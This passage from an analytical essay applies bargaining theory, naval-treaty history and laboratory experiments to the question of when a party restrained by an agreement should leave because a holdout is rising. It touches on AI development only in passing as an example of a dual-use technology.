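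Debt can also make war more likely. Slantchev (2012) notes in *Borrowed Power* that states often borrow to pay for their armies and are more likely to default if they lose a war than if they win or stay at peace. They therefore expect to repay more of their debt if they stay at peace than if they fight. A state can borrow so much to arm itself that it cannot afford peace on any terms its opponent would accept. Credit helps preserve peace only if the rising side spends the money on reassuring its rival.

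### Trading away power

Borrowing compensates the declining side for a shift that still takes place. The two sides could also bargain over the shift itself. In Chadefaux's model this is enough to prevent war, however large the shift would have been, and he argues that states have often done it. After the First World War, the United States announced that it would build a navy "second to none," which alarmed Britain. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their fleets, and the settlement involved destroying 15 finished warships and 11 unfinished ones. Warships take years to replace, so scrapping them was a more convincing commitment than a promise not to use them.

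Some bargains address the sources of power. In 1951 France and West Germany joined the European Coal and Steel Community, which put two industries essential to war under a common authority. The authority could fine members but not force them to comply, and its monitoring would have given early warning of rearmament. Unlike the treaty imposed on Germany in 1919, the Community did not hold back the German economy.

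A rising state may also limit its own power without a treaty. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Chadefaux thinks that such restraint is common and that historians overlook it because nothing happens. He may be right, but his argument is hard to test because any quiet period can be counted as evidence for it.

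Bargains over power are harder when the source of power has other uses. In Chadefaux's example, China might refuse to slow its economy merely to reassure its neighbors. AI chips pose the same problem, because the chips that could give a holdout a strategic lead also serve its paying customers. Bargains are also harder when the source of power is difficult to divide, as with Fearon's forts and islands or a first nuclear weapon. The only concession a state can make may then be too small to satisfy the other side or so large that the state itself becomes vulnerable.

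Unequal patience can also cause a war when the same asset provides both income and power. The declining side wants a large share now, because a small share would leave it weaker next year. A patient rising side can agree, since it expects to recover the loss as it grows, but an impatient one will not give up much today for a better future. By this logic, the most dangerous pairing would be a patient declining state and an impatient rising one. Chadefaux suggests that these might be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, but he warns that nobody can observe a government's patience directly.

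*Commitment Problems and War in International Bargaining* (Amann and Leonhardt, 2013) also finds that a commitment problem need not lead to war, even when the two sides' bargaining positions change substantially. It adds that commitment problems can cause war in ways other than through shifts in military power. Both findings count against treating a shift in power as proof of a danger of war, which is common in discussions of rising powers.

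### Half-measures can make things worse

Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, show that giving a rising state more of what it wants can fail to calm it because of how the other side reacts. Two players in their model share a territory, and each decides whether to challenge the existing division by claiming as much as the other would concede. If only one challenges, the other gives way, but if both do, they fight. Each player knows how costly a challenge would be for itself but not for its opponent, so they can end up in a war that neither would have chosen with full information.

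They then consider two equally strong players, one of which holds less of the territory. The player with less territory represents a rising power whose possessions have not yet caught up with its strength. It is the more aggressive of the two because it has less to lose in a war and more to gain.

If territory is divided very unequally, transferring some to the rising power makes both players less aggressive. The rising power has less to complain about, and the established power, which had been acting partly out of fear, has less to fear. If the division is already nearly equal, transferring a little more makes hardly any difference, since one side becomes less aggressive as the other becomes more so. In between, a more equal division can increase the risk of war because the established power becomes more aggressive when it has less to lose and more to win back.

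The model holds military strength equal and varies only who owns what, so it deals with accommodating a shift that has already happened. Still, it suggests that concessions to a strong newcomer may have to be large to do any good. A modest offer to a holdout could leave it dissatisfied while making the restrained parties more willing to fight for what they gave up.

Baliga and Sjöström also find that making conflict more costly does not always make it rarer. Unlike in the basic model, a moderate increase in the cost of conflict from a low level can encourage challenges, because each side expects the other to give way. Only very high costs discourage both sides from challenging. The published version (Baliga and Sjöström 2020) includes the same result.

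### What an analyst needs to know about a shift

An analyst has to weigh the size of a power shift against an estimate of what a conflict would destroy, and consider its speed together with a forecast of how long the shift will last. The analyst also has to find out how well others can see the shift, whether the rising side could choose to stop it, and whether that side can offer compensation.

These questions have mixed answers for the third fishing town. Its fleet grows by only a few boats a year, but the growth pays for itself and could continue for a long time. The boats are in plain view, so the other towns are unlikely to act on a false alarm. The town chooses to build them, so its neighbors could persuade it to stop with a good enough threat or offer. It could share this year's catch or sell boats, but selling boats would reassure nobody if it could buy them back within a month.

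A holdout that is developing AI would be harder to judge. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is public, but they learn little from this about what the developer has kept private or how likely it is to make a sudden advance. The formal models predict mistaken attacks and failed attempts at compensation under these conditions.

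## From war to withdrawal: when leaving early beats waiting

Early exit, unlike a successful preventive attack, does not stop the rival's growth. It may also be easier to postpone. In the earlier war example, fighting is worth 11.2 to the declining side before the power shift but only 6.4 afterward, so waiting loses that side much of what it could gain by attacking. The mayor of a restrained fishing town, however, may be able to drop the cap next spring as easily as this spring. If she waits, she falls a little further behind but gets another year of the agreement, so expecting the holdout to be dangerous in five years is not enough reason to leave now.

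Leaving before the power shift makes sense only if leaving later would work less well. It could work less well because the party needs a long time to get back to full speed, because the holdout's lead may become impossible to close, or because the party may find out too late how far ahead the holdout is.

Some theorists see less of a difference between attacking and leaving. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats invasion, sanctions and matching a rival's arms as equivalent, because each is an expensive way to preserve a state's relative power. But any of these responses also ends the game in the model. That is reasonable for an invasion but less so for leaving an agreement, since a party that leaves can sometimes come back a year later if the other members are still willing.

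### One more year of restraint

Suppose, using invented numbers, that restraint is worth 10 a year to a party, but the party also loses ground to a holdout. That loss is 4 in the first year and grows by half each year, to 6, 9 and then 13.5. If the party leaves, it gives up the 10 but loses no more ground. It should stay for three years, which bring net gains of 6, 4 and 1, and leave before the fourth, which would bring a net loss of 3.5.

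The party can foresee the loss of 13.5 from the start, but it has no reason to act on it until year four. A restart lag can make it leave earlier. Suppose the party needs a year to return to full speed, and during that year it keeps losing ground without the benefits of the agreement. If it leaves before year four, it gains 1 in year three and then loses 13.5 while it restarts, for a total of −12.5. If it leaves before year three, it loses 9 while it restarts and nothing afterward. Leaving a year earlier is better, even though the party gives up a gain in year three.

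| Yearly loss of position | Exit without a restart lag | Exit with a one-year restart lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 every year | Never | Never |
| 4, 6, 9, 13.5 | Before year four | Before year three |
| 4, 8, 16 | Before year three | Before year two |

Without a lag, the party compares the 10 with this year's loss, but with a one-year lag it compares the 10 with next year's loss, which it would suffer while restarting if it delayed leaving. A fixed fee for leaving would not give it this reason to leave sooner, because the fee would be the same next year.

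A party deciding whether to leave should count only the losses that leaving would prevent. If the holdout would gain 5 of the 13.5 in year four even if the party left, leaving would save only 8.5. A party without a restart lag should then stay for another year. A party can easily blame its restraint for all of a rival's progress, and it will then leave too soon.

### Leaving before a deadline

Yearly losses are a poor measure when a holdout's lead can become irreversible, because the restrained party then has a deadline for leaving. Suppose the party expects the lead to become irreversible at month 24, but its estimate may be six months too late, so the real date could be month 18. If restarting takes nine months, the last safe time to leave is month 9, fifteen months before the party expects the lead to become irreversible.

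| Possible error in the estimate | Restart lag | Last safe exit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | Month 9 |
| 1 month | 9 months | Month 14 |
| 6 months | 3 months | Month 15 |
| 1 month | 3 months | Month 20 |

The party can stay one month longer for each month cut from the error or the lag. If they totaled 24 months, it would have to leave on the day it joined.

This very cautious rule treats an irreversible lead as so bad that no benefit from the agreement could justify even a small risk of it. A company that feared losing some customers would have no reason to be so strict. The rule also assumes that returning to full speed by the deadline is enough, but a party that has fallen behind may need more time to catch up.

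The pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 illustrates a restart lag. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing voluntarily, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Time's *The Atom*, a magazine report from the period, said most military experts and scientists thought the Soviets must have prepared for at least a year. Ogle's history describes the American return to testing as technically agonizing and very expensive. Although the Soviet Union had joined the pause rather than held out, the disadvantage of restarting slowly was the same. Kennedy (1962), in *President Kennedy on Disarmament and Testing*, argued that a country refraining from tests "obviously cannot match the gains of a nation conducting tests."

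Kennedy was still willing to pause testing again. In Kennedy (1963), *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, he put off underground tests during treaty talks but kept the ability to resume "at any time." This readiness makes waiting safer, but it may also worry the other side, because a party that can restart quickly gives less warning if it decides to break its word.

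### What a party gives up by leaving

The holdout's growth may stall. In the first example, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the yearly loss falls back to 4 before year four and stays there. The average loss for that year is then about 11.1, so the party can expect to lose 1.1 by staying. But by the end of the year, the party will know whether the growth has stalled. If so, the agreement is worth a net 6 in each later year. A one-in-four chance of just one such year is worth 1.5, which is more than the expected loss of 1.1, so a party without a restart lag should stay if leaving would end the agreement for good. If it could easily rejoin, it would have less to lose by leaving and waiting to see whether the growth stalls.

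Leaving may also cause the race the party fears. Suppose the holdout responds by speeding up, which costs the party 4 a year. Leaving before year four would then save 9.5 instead of 13.5, and the party should wait another year. Former partners may be an even bigger problem. If one of the two restrained fishing towns drops its cap, the other will probably build boats too, leaving the first with two growing competitors instead of one.

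When there is a deadline, a hostile reaction can make an early exit more urgent as well as more harmful to the party that leaves. If leaving would make the holdout's lead irreversible four months sooner, the last safe exit in the nine-month case would move from month 9 to month 5. A party that had waited until month 6 could not safely leave or stay.

### Changing the terms instead of leaving

So far, the party has had to choose between the agreement as written and no agreement. The members could also change the terms. Economists have studied how this works when no court enforces a contract, using employment as an example.

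Thomas and Worrall's *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (1988) models a firm and a worker who can each walk away at any time without penalty. Wages elsewhere rise and fall at random. The worker dislikes risk and the firm does not mind it, so both can gain if the firm pays a fairly steady wage. But the worker is tempted to leave when wages elsewhere are high, and the firm is tempted to hire someone cheaper when they are low. The contract is self-enforcing if neither side ever has a reason to break it.

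In the best such contract, each going wage has a range of contract wages around it. The contract wage stays the same while it is inside the current range, and otherwise changes by the smallest amount that brings it back inside. If a worker earns 100 and a boom moves the range to 106–125, the firm raises the wage to 106, which may be well below what new hires earn elsewhere. If the range then falls to 92–112, the wage stays at 106. If a slump then lowers the range to 80–95, the wage drops to 95.

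Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, add a cost of quitting. The worker stays as long as

V ≥ χ − C,

where V is the value of everything the worker can expect from the contract, χ (chi) is the value of the best alternative, and C is the cost of quitting. The firm has a condition of the same form. V includes future pay, so a promise of later raises can sometimes keep a worker who is underpaid today. If no wage satisfies both conditions, the contract ends.

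An agreement on restraint can work similarly. As a holdout grows, leaving becomes more attractive and χ rises. With fixed terms, the agreement may fail even though a looser version would still be better for every member. In year four of the first example, the party gains 10 from restraint and loses 13.5. If a looser limit reduced the benefit by 2 but prevented 6 of the loss, staying would bring a net gain of 0.5, and the party would have no reason to leave that year. Loosening the limit works only if it reduces the loss by more than it reduces the benefit. Otherwise the other members would have to compensate the party with at least 3.5.

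The comparison has a limit. The wage contract lasts because good and bad years alternate, so each side can expect its turn to benefit, but a holdout that keeps growing pushes the terms in the same direction every year, until the agreement restrains almost nothing. The members also have to know how tempted each of them is to leave. Halac, in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studies contracts in which one party has private information about its alternatives, and gives the example of a union that cannot tell whether a firm secretly plans to move its factory. A member that asks for looser terms could likewise be exaggerating its temptation to leave.

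The United States, France and Britain put terms of this kind into the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which they signed in London in March 1936. Japan stayed out. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or any other party to the Washington treaty of 1922 did not accept the lower figure by April 1937. If a country outside the treaty built ships beyond the limits, each member could exceed them too, but only as far as its own security required. It first had to give notice, explain its reasons, consult the others and wait three months.

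Britain feared that using this "escalator clause" would bring down the whole treaty system, according to a telegram published by the US State Department. In early 1938, reports said that Japan was building larger battleships. In *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, the American diplomat Johnson described a meeting at which the French representative said his government had not been able to confirm the reports and asked Britain and the United States to consider the consequences of a "first departure" from the treaty.

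Hull, the American secretary of state, was less patient. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he argued that Japan's refusal to give information left the members no choice but to accept the reports. He wanted no upper limit on battleships, and warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on. Even so, the three countries agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons that June. According to Hansard (1938), the record of debates in the British Parliament, Britain had wanted a lower figure and said it would keep its own ships to 40,000 tons for the time being.

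The treaty therefore survived a holdout's growth by changing its terms, as the wage model would suggest. It was an easy case in one respect, because a three-month delay did little harm when battleships took years to build. War began in Europe fourteen months later, so we don't know how long the new limit would have lasted.

The episode is weaker evidence that leaving provokes a rival. According to *Navy Strength*, a news report from April 1938, Japanese naval circles said that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the treaty powers did. But Japan had started building the Yamato, a battleship far above the old limit, in November 1937. As a holdout, it had an incentive to blame the treaty powers for what it was going to do anyway.

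### Inspections and the secrets they reveal

Better information about a holdout lets a restrained party wait longer before leaving, though it does not slow the holdout down. In the second example, reducing the possible error from six months to one let the party wait five months longer. A holdout has no duty to admit inspectors, so the party has to rely mostly on spies, satellites and public reports. Inspections matter for the members, and for whether a holdout could join on terms that the others would trust.

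Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are the main reason agreements to limit weapons are so rare. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to be sure it has not. Inspections have to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or to build up its own arms. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states make no deal.

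A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a secret program has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in any round and costs 1. Success would be worth 60 more to the cheating state than being caught and punished, so cheating brings an average gain of 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The most that the other side can offer for honesty is an extra 10, which the cheat loses if inspectors find the program or if it succeeds and becomes visible. If inspectors find an unfinished program with probability τ (tau), honesty is the better choice when

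(0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10 ≥ 5,

or when τ is at least about 0.44. Suppose inspections that thorough are safe, and only above 0.6 would they reveal enough to make an attack tempting. A deal can then use any level between 0.44 and 0.6. If the danger starts at 0.4, no level works.

If inspections revealed nothing useful for an attack, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. With perfect inspections, the other side would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never made a deal. This result does not fully apply to a party that restrains itself under the deal and needs time to restart, because the basic model assumes that the inspecting state keeps its full ability to respond. For example, a town that lets its shipwright move away because of an agreement responds more slowly than if it had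 never joined.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept inspectors out of places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces. The office that hid the weapons programs also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that when there is no deal, a state in their model keeps inspectors out to avoid exposing its weaknesses, even though everyone already knows it is arming. A holdout's secrecy is therefore poor evidence of how fast it is growing.

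Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, but later decided it could not accept them on its own territory either. The 1987 treaty used a narrower method. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector, though each side would have to trust that the other had not infiltrated the inspectors.

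The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows how important their cases were, but not how many arms races were caused by fear of inspections. Their best evidence is documents in which officials themselves cited this fear. The British Admiralty, for instance, opposed inspections between the world wars because they might show that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low.

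### Technology with civilian and military uses

An agreement is harder to monitor if the technology it covers also has peaceful uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that almost every military technology has civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements succeed. They consider how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the versions look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is widely used, inspectors are more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

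| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognize** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements that avoid or restrict inspections: warships, aircraft |
| **Military version hard to recognize** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | Almost no agreements: drones, cyber weapons, satellites from the 1970s |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some more than once because they changed over time, for a total of 29 cases. Five cases were both hard to recognize and widely used, a combination they call the "dead zone." The only agreement in that group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

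As satellites improved, limits on space weapons became harder to agree on because civilian spacecraft were harder to tell apart from weapons. In the 1960s, American intelligence expected to be able to tell a scientific satellite from one carrying a nuclear weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused and could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

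Missiles, by contrast, became easier to limit. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, but the two superpowers agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the missiles were now in underground silos while space rockets still used large, well-known launch sites. The two explanations are compatible. If Coe and Vaynman are right, better surveillance might be enough to make a new technology controllable, but if Vaynman and Volpe are right, much depends on whether its military and civilian versions become more distinct.

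Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to fail. The difference between a military and a civilian AI system may lie deep in the code, and states will not want to show each other code that they use throughout their armed forces and economies. AI is not among the 24 technologies in the data set, which leaves out technologies that only support or improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind, so their forecast goes beyond the cases they tested.

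An agreement to slow all frontier AI development would not require inspectors to tell military systems from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to identify the military ones. Such a ban would have been easier to monitor, but the economic sacrifice might have been too great. Slowing civilian AI would involve the same kind of sacrifice, which a holdout would avoid.

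For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they possess. Other states can observe an attack on a satellite, for example, without inspecting the spacecraft beforehand. They acknowledge that states can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable if the damage is limited and the response is quick. But a restrained party that needs nine months to restart might not learn of a violation until the holdout's lead was irreversible.

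## Laboratory and survey experiments

The formal models assume that people anticipate what a rival will do once it is stronger, and act before that happens. Historical cases are a poor test of this assumption, because a government that faces a fast-rising rival usually has other reasons to fight as well. In a laboratory, experimenters can randomly assign players to a game with a commitment problem or a similar game without one. Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) did this in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem* to estimate how the problem affects people's bargaining choices. Other experimenters have varied the players' strength, how long the game lasts and whether promises are binding.

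### Two pies and one chance to fight while strong

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students at Nanjing Audit University in China play a two-stage game. The students played 20 rounds, usually with a new partner each time, and earned about $10 for the hour. In each round, one player was rising and the other declining, but the instructions called them Person A and Person B and did not mention war.

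In stage one, the rising player offers the declining player a share of 10 tokens and announces a plan for sharing another 10 in stage two. The declining player can accept or fight, with an 80 percent chance of winning a fight. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, the winner takes all 20, and the round ends. If the declining player accepts, the rising player offers a share of the second 10 tokens, which may differ from the plan. The declining player can fight then too, but with only a 30 percent chance of winning, and a fight cancels the first division.

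Only the declining player can start a fight, so nobody fights for fear of being attacked. This separates preventive motives from preemptive ones.

The prediction comes from working backward. A fight in stage two is worth 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 token to the declining player, so if that player already has at least 1 token from stage one, the rising player can keep the whole second pie without provoking a fight. The declining player can therefore count on at most 10 tokens without a fight, and only if the rising player gives up the entire first pie. A fight in stage one is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens, so the declining player should fight immediately, whatever the offer. A split of 12 and 8 would leave both players better off, but the rising player would have to hand over at least 2 tokens in stage two, when nothing would compel it to.

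If the declining player's first chance of winning is 70 percent instead of 80, an early fight is worth only 9 tokens to that player, so an offer of 9 or 10 is enough to prevent it. The threshold for an early fight is 75 percent, so theory predicts one in every round of the 80 percent version and in none of the 70 percent version.

Declining players fought early in 56.6 percent of rounds in the first version and 41.0 percent in the second. The difference is in the predicted direction and very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the predicted difference between 100 percent and zero.

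The rising players behaved more as predicted. In the 80 percent version, they offered an average of 8.3 tokens in stage one and offered all 10 in 54.3 percent of rounds. In stage two, once they were stronger, they offered an average of 0.47 tokens, so the declining players were right to expect little. The announced plans had no measurable effect on whether the declining players fought.

The two versions differed most clearly when the rising player offered all 10 tokens, which should be enough to prevent a fight in the 70 percent version but not in the 80 percent version. Declining players fought in 25.1 percent of these rounds in the 70 percent version and 46.8 percent in the 80 percent version. When the offer was below 9 tokens, which is too low in both versions, they fought in 53.6 and 69.3 percent of rounds, a difference that could be due to chance.

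This comparison has a weakness as a test of the commitment problem. The second version makes the power shift smaller by making the declining player weaker at the start, which also lowers the chance of winning an early fight. A player who never thought about stage two might fight less at 70 percent for that reason alone.

### Promises that the computer enforces

Another version avoids this weakness. The declining player again has an 80 percent chance of winning at first, and an early fight is still worth 11 tokens. But the computer carries out the plan the rising player announced for stage two, so the rising player can keep the peace by offering a total of 11 tokens over the two stages. Early fighting fell from 56.6 to 44.3 percent. This drop is the best evidence in the study that the inability to make binding promises causes some of the fighting.

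It also shows that enforcement alone is not enough to prevent fighting. In 42.2 percent of rounds, the rising player offered fewer than 11 tokens in total, and declining players fought after 59.8 percent of these offers. They still fought after 31.8 percent of offers of 11 or more.

In theory, binding promises should raise the rising player's earnings from −1 token to 9. In the experiment, rising players earned an average of 3.6 tokens with binding promises and 3.7 without them, partly because they sometimes offered more than they needed to. Binding promises raised the declining players' earnings from 10.2 tokens to 11.8. A holdout that expected a similar result would have little reason to make a binding promise.

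The table compares all seven versions, including four more that Abbink and colleagues tested.

| Version | Value of an early fight to the declining player | Prediction | Early fights, all rounds | Early fights after an offer of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent chance of winning at first | 11 | Fight | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| 70 percent chance at first | 9 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| 80 percent, with binding promises | 11 | Peace | 44.3% | Not comparable |
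| 80 percent, with chat | 11 | Fight | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| 80 percent, same partner throughout | 11 | Fight | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| 80 percent, fighting costs 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| 80 percent, fighting costs 1 | 15 | Fight | 71.8% | 65.2% |

The cost of fighting had the largest effect. When a fight cost each player 9 tokens, early fighting had almost disappeared by the later rounds. When it cost 1 token, declining players fought in most rounds, and offering them the whole first pie hardly reduced the fighting. Abbink and colleagues note the awkward implication that the easiest way to make war more costly is to build more destructive weapons.

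The low-cost version resembles early exit in one respect, since leaving an agreement usually destroys much less than a war. But fighting was attractive in that version because it offered an 80 percent chance of winning everything, whereas a party that leaves an agreement wins nothing from the holdout.

### Why talking helped when announced plans did not

In the chat version, the two players could message each other freely for two minutes before each round. Early fighting fell by nearly half, to a lower rate than with binding promises. In theory, the messages should have had no effect, because the rising player could break any promise.

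The messages helped players settle on one of two deals. The declining player received either all of the first pie and none of the second, or half of each. Both deals gave each player 10 tokens, but under the equal split the declining player accepted 5 tokens and had to rely on the rising player for the other 5. Declining players fought after 66.1 percent of 5-token offers without chat and 31.2 percent with chat.

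Abbink and colleagues doubt that chat worked by making the announced plans more believable, because the size of the planned offer still had no effect on fighting. But someone who accepts 5 tokens instead of taking a gamble worth 11 must have some confidence in the other player. Even if seeing a planned offer on a screen does not create that confidence, talking about what is fair may do so.

Playing the same partner in every round also reduced fighting, to 37.4 percent, and the difference from the rate with chat could be due to chance. But a pair that fought in one round was about 37 percentage points more likely to fight in the next. Some of this may only reflect differences between pairs, but it fits the idea that a breakdown makes the next deal harder to reach.

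Rising players earned more in both versions than in the basic game, so they had a good reason to keep talking. Declining players earned about as much as before.

Other experiments with unenforced promises have had mixed results. Sheremeta and Shields (2013) found that people often keep to a settlement they could ignore. Abbink and colleagues describe the settlement as a coin flip for a prize, after which a dissatisfied player could still start a contest for it. Groups that chose to use the settlement procedure kept to it more reliably, but only if choosing it had cost them something. This resembles the common argument that a costly pledge reveals who is serious. However, the cost also discouraged some groups from joining, and overall conflict was higher than when the procedure was free or compulsory. In an earlier experiment, Kimbrough and Sheremeta found that side payments between rivals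 reduced conflict only when they were binding.

In the coin-flip experiment, neither side grew stronger while the settlement was in force. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people honor an unwelcome result than of whether they trust someone who will soon be able to ignore them.

### A longer future can mean more fighting

The bargaining model predicts, counterintuitively, that patience makes it harder to reach a deal with a rising rival. Tingley tested this prediction in *The Dark Side of the Future*, using Fearon's version of the model with 72 students and real money.

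One player proposes how to split a pie worth 1, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After each period the computer decides at random whether there will be another, with a 30 percent chance of continuing for half the students and a 70 percent chance for the other half. Rejecting an offer costs each player 0.2 and leads to a lottery for the pie in this and every later period. The rising player's chance of winning the lottery is 30 percent in the first period and 70 percent from then on.

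With a 30 percent chance of continuing, the players can expect about 1.43 pies in all. Rejecting the first offer is worth 0.7 × 1.43 − 0.2, or 0.8, to the declining player. An offer of 0.73 matches that, because later periods are worth an expected 0.07 more. With a 70 percent chance of continuing, the players can expect 3.33 pies, and rejecting is worth 2.13. No first offer is enough, because even receiving the whole pie would give the declining player only 1.56, including everything it could expect later.

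Each student played every other student in the session once, and then again in a second set of games. In the second set, declining players rejected 63 percent of first offers when the future was long and 51 percent when it was short. This difference is only borderline evidence, partly because many of the offers were too low to accept in either case. Among offers of at least 0.7, the rejection rates were 61 and 35 percent, which is much stronger evidence.

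A longer future also made the losses from fighting smaller relative to what the players could divide. Together, the two players lost 0.4 in a fight, which was 28 percent of everything they could expect to divide in the short game but only 12 percent in the long one. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the fear of being weak for a long time. In a real war, a longer future might also mean longer-lasting damage.

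McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, reached a similar result in an independent experiment with a different model and different rules. They assumed that open conflict changes the two sides' later positions, while a settlement leaves the rivalry in place. Their subjects were also more likely to choose risky conflict as the future became more important.

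In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) compared Fearon's two main explanations for war, commitment problems and private information, by varying whether players faced each one. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. Players who already had a strong reason to fight may not have needed a second one, so private information could still cause conflict in other settings. Quek also looked for the same reasoning in Japan's decision to go to war in 1941.

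These results suggest that more openness may not be enough to keep a restrained party in an agreement if that party expects a holdout to overtake it and dictate terms for years. Better information helped in the earlier deadline example because the party was unsure of the date, but the players in these games already knew exactly when power would shift.

### Why people miss the predictions in both directions

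In Abbink and colleagues' basic game, theory predicts that declining players will always fight, but they often accepted offers instead. One likely reason is that fighting is risky. A declining player who is offered the whole first pie can accept 10 tokens for certain or fight, with an 80 percent chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20 percent chance of losing 5. Fighting yields only 1 token more on average, which many people would not consider worth the risk. Governments and companies might not be as cautious, especially if they see both options as dangerous.

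Fairness is another possible reason, since 10 tokens are half of the 20 available. But when fighting cost only 1 token, declining players rejected the same split 65.2 percent of the time. They seem to value an equal split, but not enough to give up 5 tokens for it.

People also tend to bargain less aggressively than their position allows. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, call this a recurring puzzle in bargaining experiments. Their subjects responded too weakly to their bargaining positions even though they had earned those positions rather than being assigned them.

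Much of the excess fighting in the 70 percent version was due to rising players who offered too little. About half of the first offers were below 9 tokens, and in theory declining players should reject offers that low. These offers account for nearly two-thirds of the early fights.

Some declining players also gave up tokens to punish low offers. In the two main versions, they fought in 11 to 12 percent of the rounds that reached stage two, even though a fight was worth only 1 token and no rising player had offered less than 3 in total. When fighting cost 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have been enough, but declining players held out for 10. Rising players learned to offer 10 almost every time, and fighting then nearly stopped.

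Experience moved behavior closer to the theory in other ways. In Tingley's first set of games, the length of the future made almost no difference to the overall rejection rate. In a small follow-up, students who had heard a lecture on repeated games made higher offers than those who had not. They also rejected offers somewhat more often, though that difference could be chance. Experienced negotiators might therefore behave more like the models' players than students do, but none of these experiments tested that.

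The differences between versions are more useful than the exact rates, and the 56.6 percent figure does not show that about half of all declining states will attack. The experiments suggest that an offer can reduce fighting even when it is too small in theory to prevent it. In theory, no offer in the basic game should prevent a fight, yet declining players fought less after an offer of 10 tokens than after one below 9. A holdout that could give restrained parties only part of what they stood to lose might still persuade some of them to wait.

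### What people say about a rising rival

Laboratory games leave out most of what makes international rivalry emotional. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley presented similar choices to Americans as short stories about their own country. He ran the surveys in late 2013 and early 2014 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay.

In the first survey, 1,372 people read about an island shared by the United States and another country. The other country would become either slightly or much more powerful and was asking for a small part of the American territory. Some respondents also read that both governments would publicly agree to the new division. Respondents then chose whether the United States should accept the proposal or reject it and risk conflict.

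Respondents were most likely to reject the proposal when the rival would become much more powerful and there would be no public agreement. A public agreement removed the effect of the large power shift but made no difference when the shift was small.

Tingley also asked people to explain their choice in their own words, and used software to group the answers by which words tended to appear together. The most common theme was that the United States should act while it was still stronger. Others wrote that the rival would come back with more demands. Both themes were more common when the power shift was large, so some respondents reasoned much as the theory assumes. But many wrote about the money and lives that a war would cost, or suggested diplomacy or selling the island. Another group worried that giving way would make the United States look weak to other countries, which is a concern about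 reputation and not about this rival's future promises.

A second survey of 1,388 people reversed the roles. In its story, the United States had become slightly or much stronger since the island was divided, and respondents decided whether it should demand more land. Most did not want it to. Support was highest when the United States had become much stronger and had not publicly agreed to the earlier division. This support depended on a sentence in the story saying that many Americans were unhappy with the division. In a separate experiment without that sentence, respondents would not support aggressive policies at all.

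People therefore seem to fear another country's growing power more than they want to use their own country's. Tingley connects this with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and with older research suggesting that people rarely see their own country as a threat. If this is right, a declining side may expect the rising side to exploit it more than the rising side's public would want, and may fight or leave an agreement unnecessarily as a result.

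The laboratory results are less reassuring. Nearly all the rising players in Nanjing took as much as they could in stage two unless they had first talked to their partners, and announced plans had no effect. Part of the difference may be that the survey respondents could be generous without losing money. They were also judging a public agreement between governments, while the laboratory players saw a plan from an anonymous stranger whom they would probably not meet in the next round. A company's public pledge has features of both settings, because the company has a reputation to lose but may also lose a great deal of money by keeping its word.

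### Fighting for everything and leaving a pact

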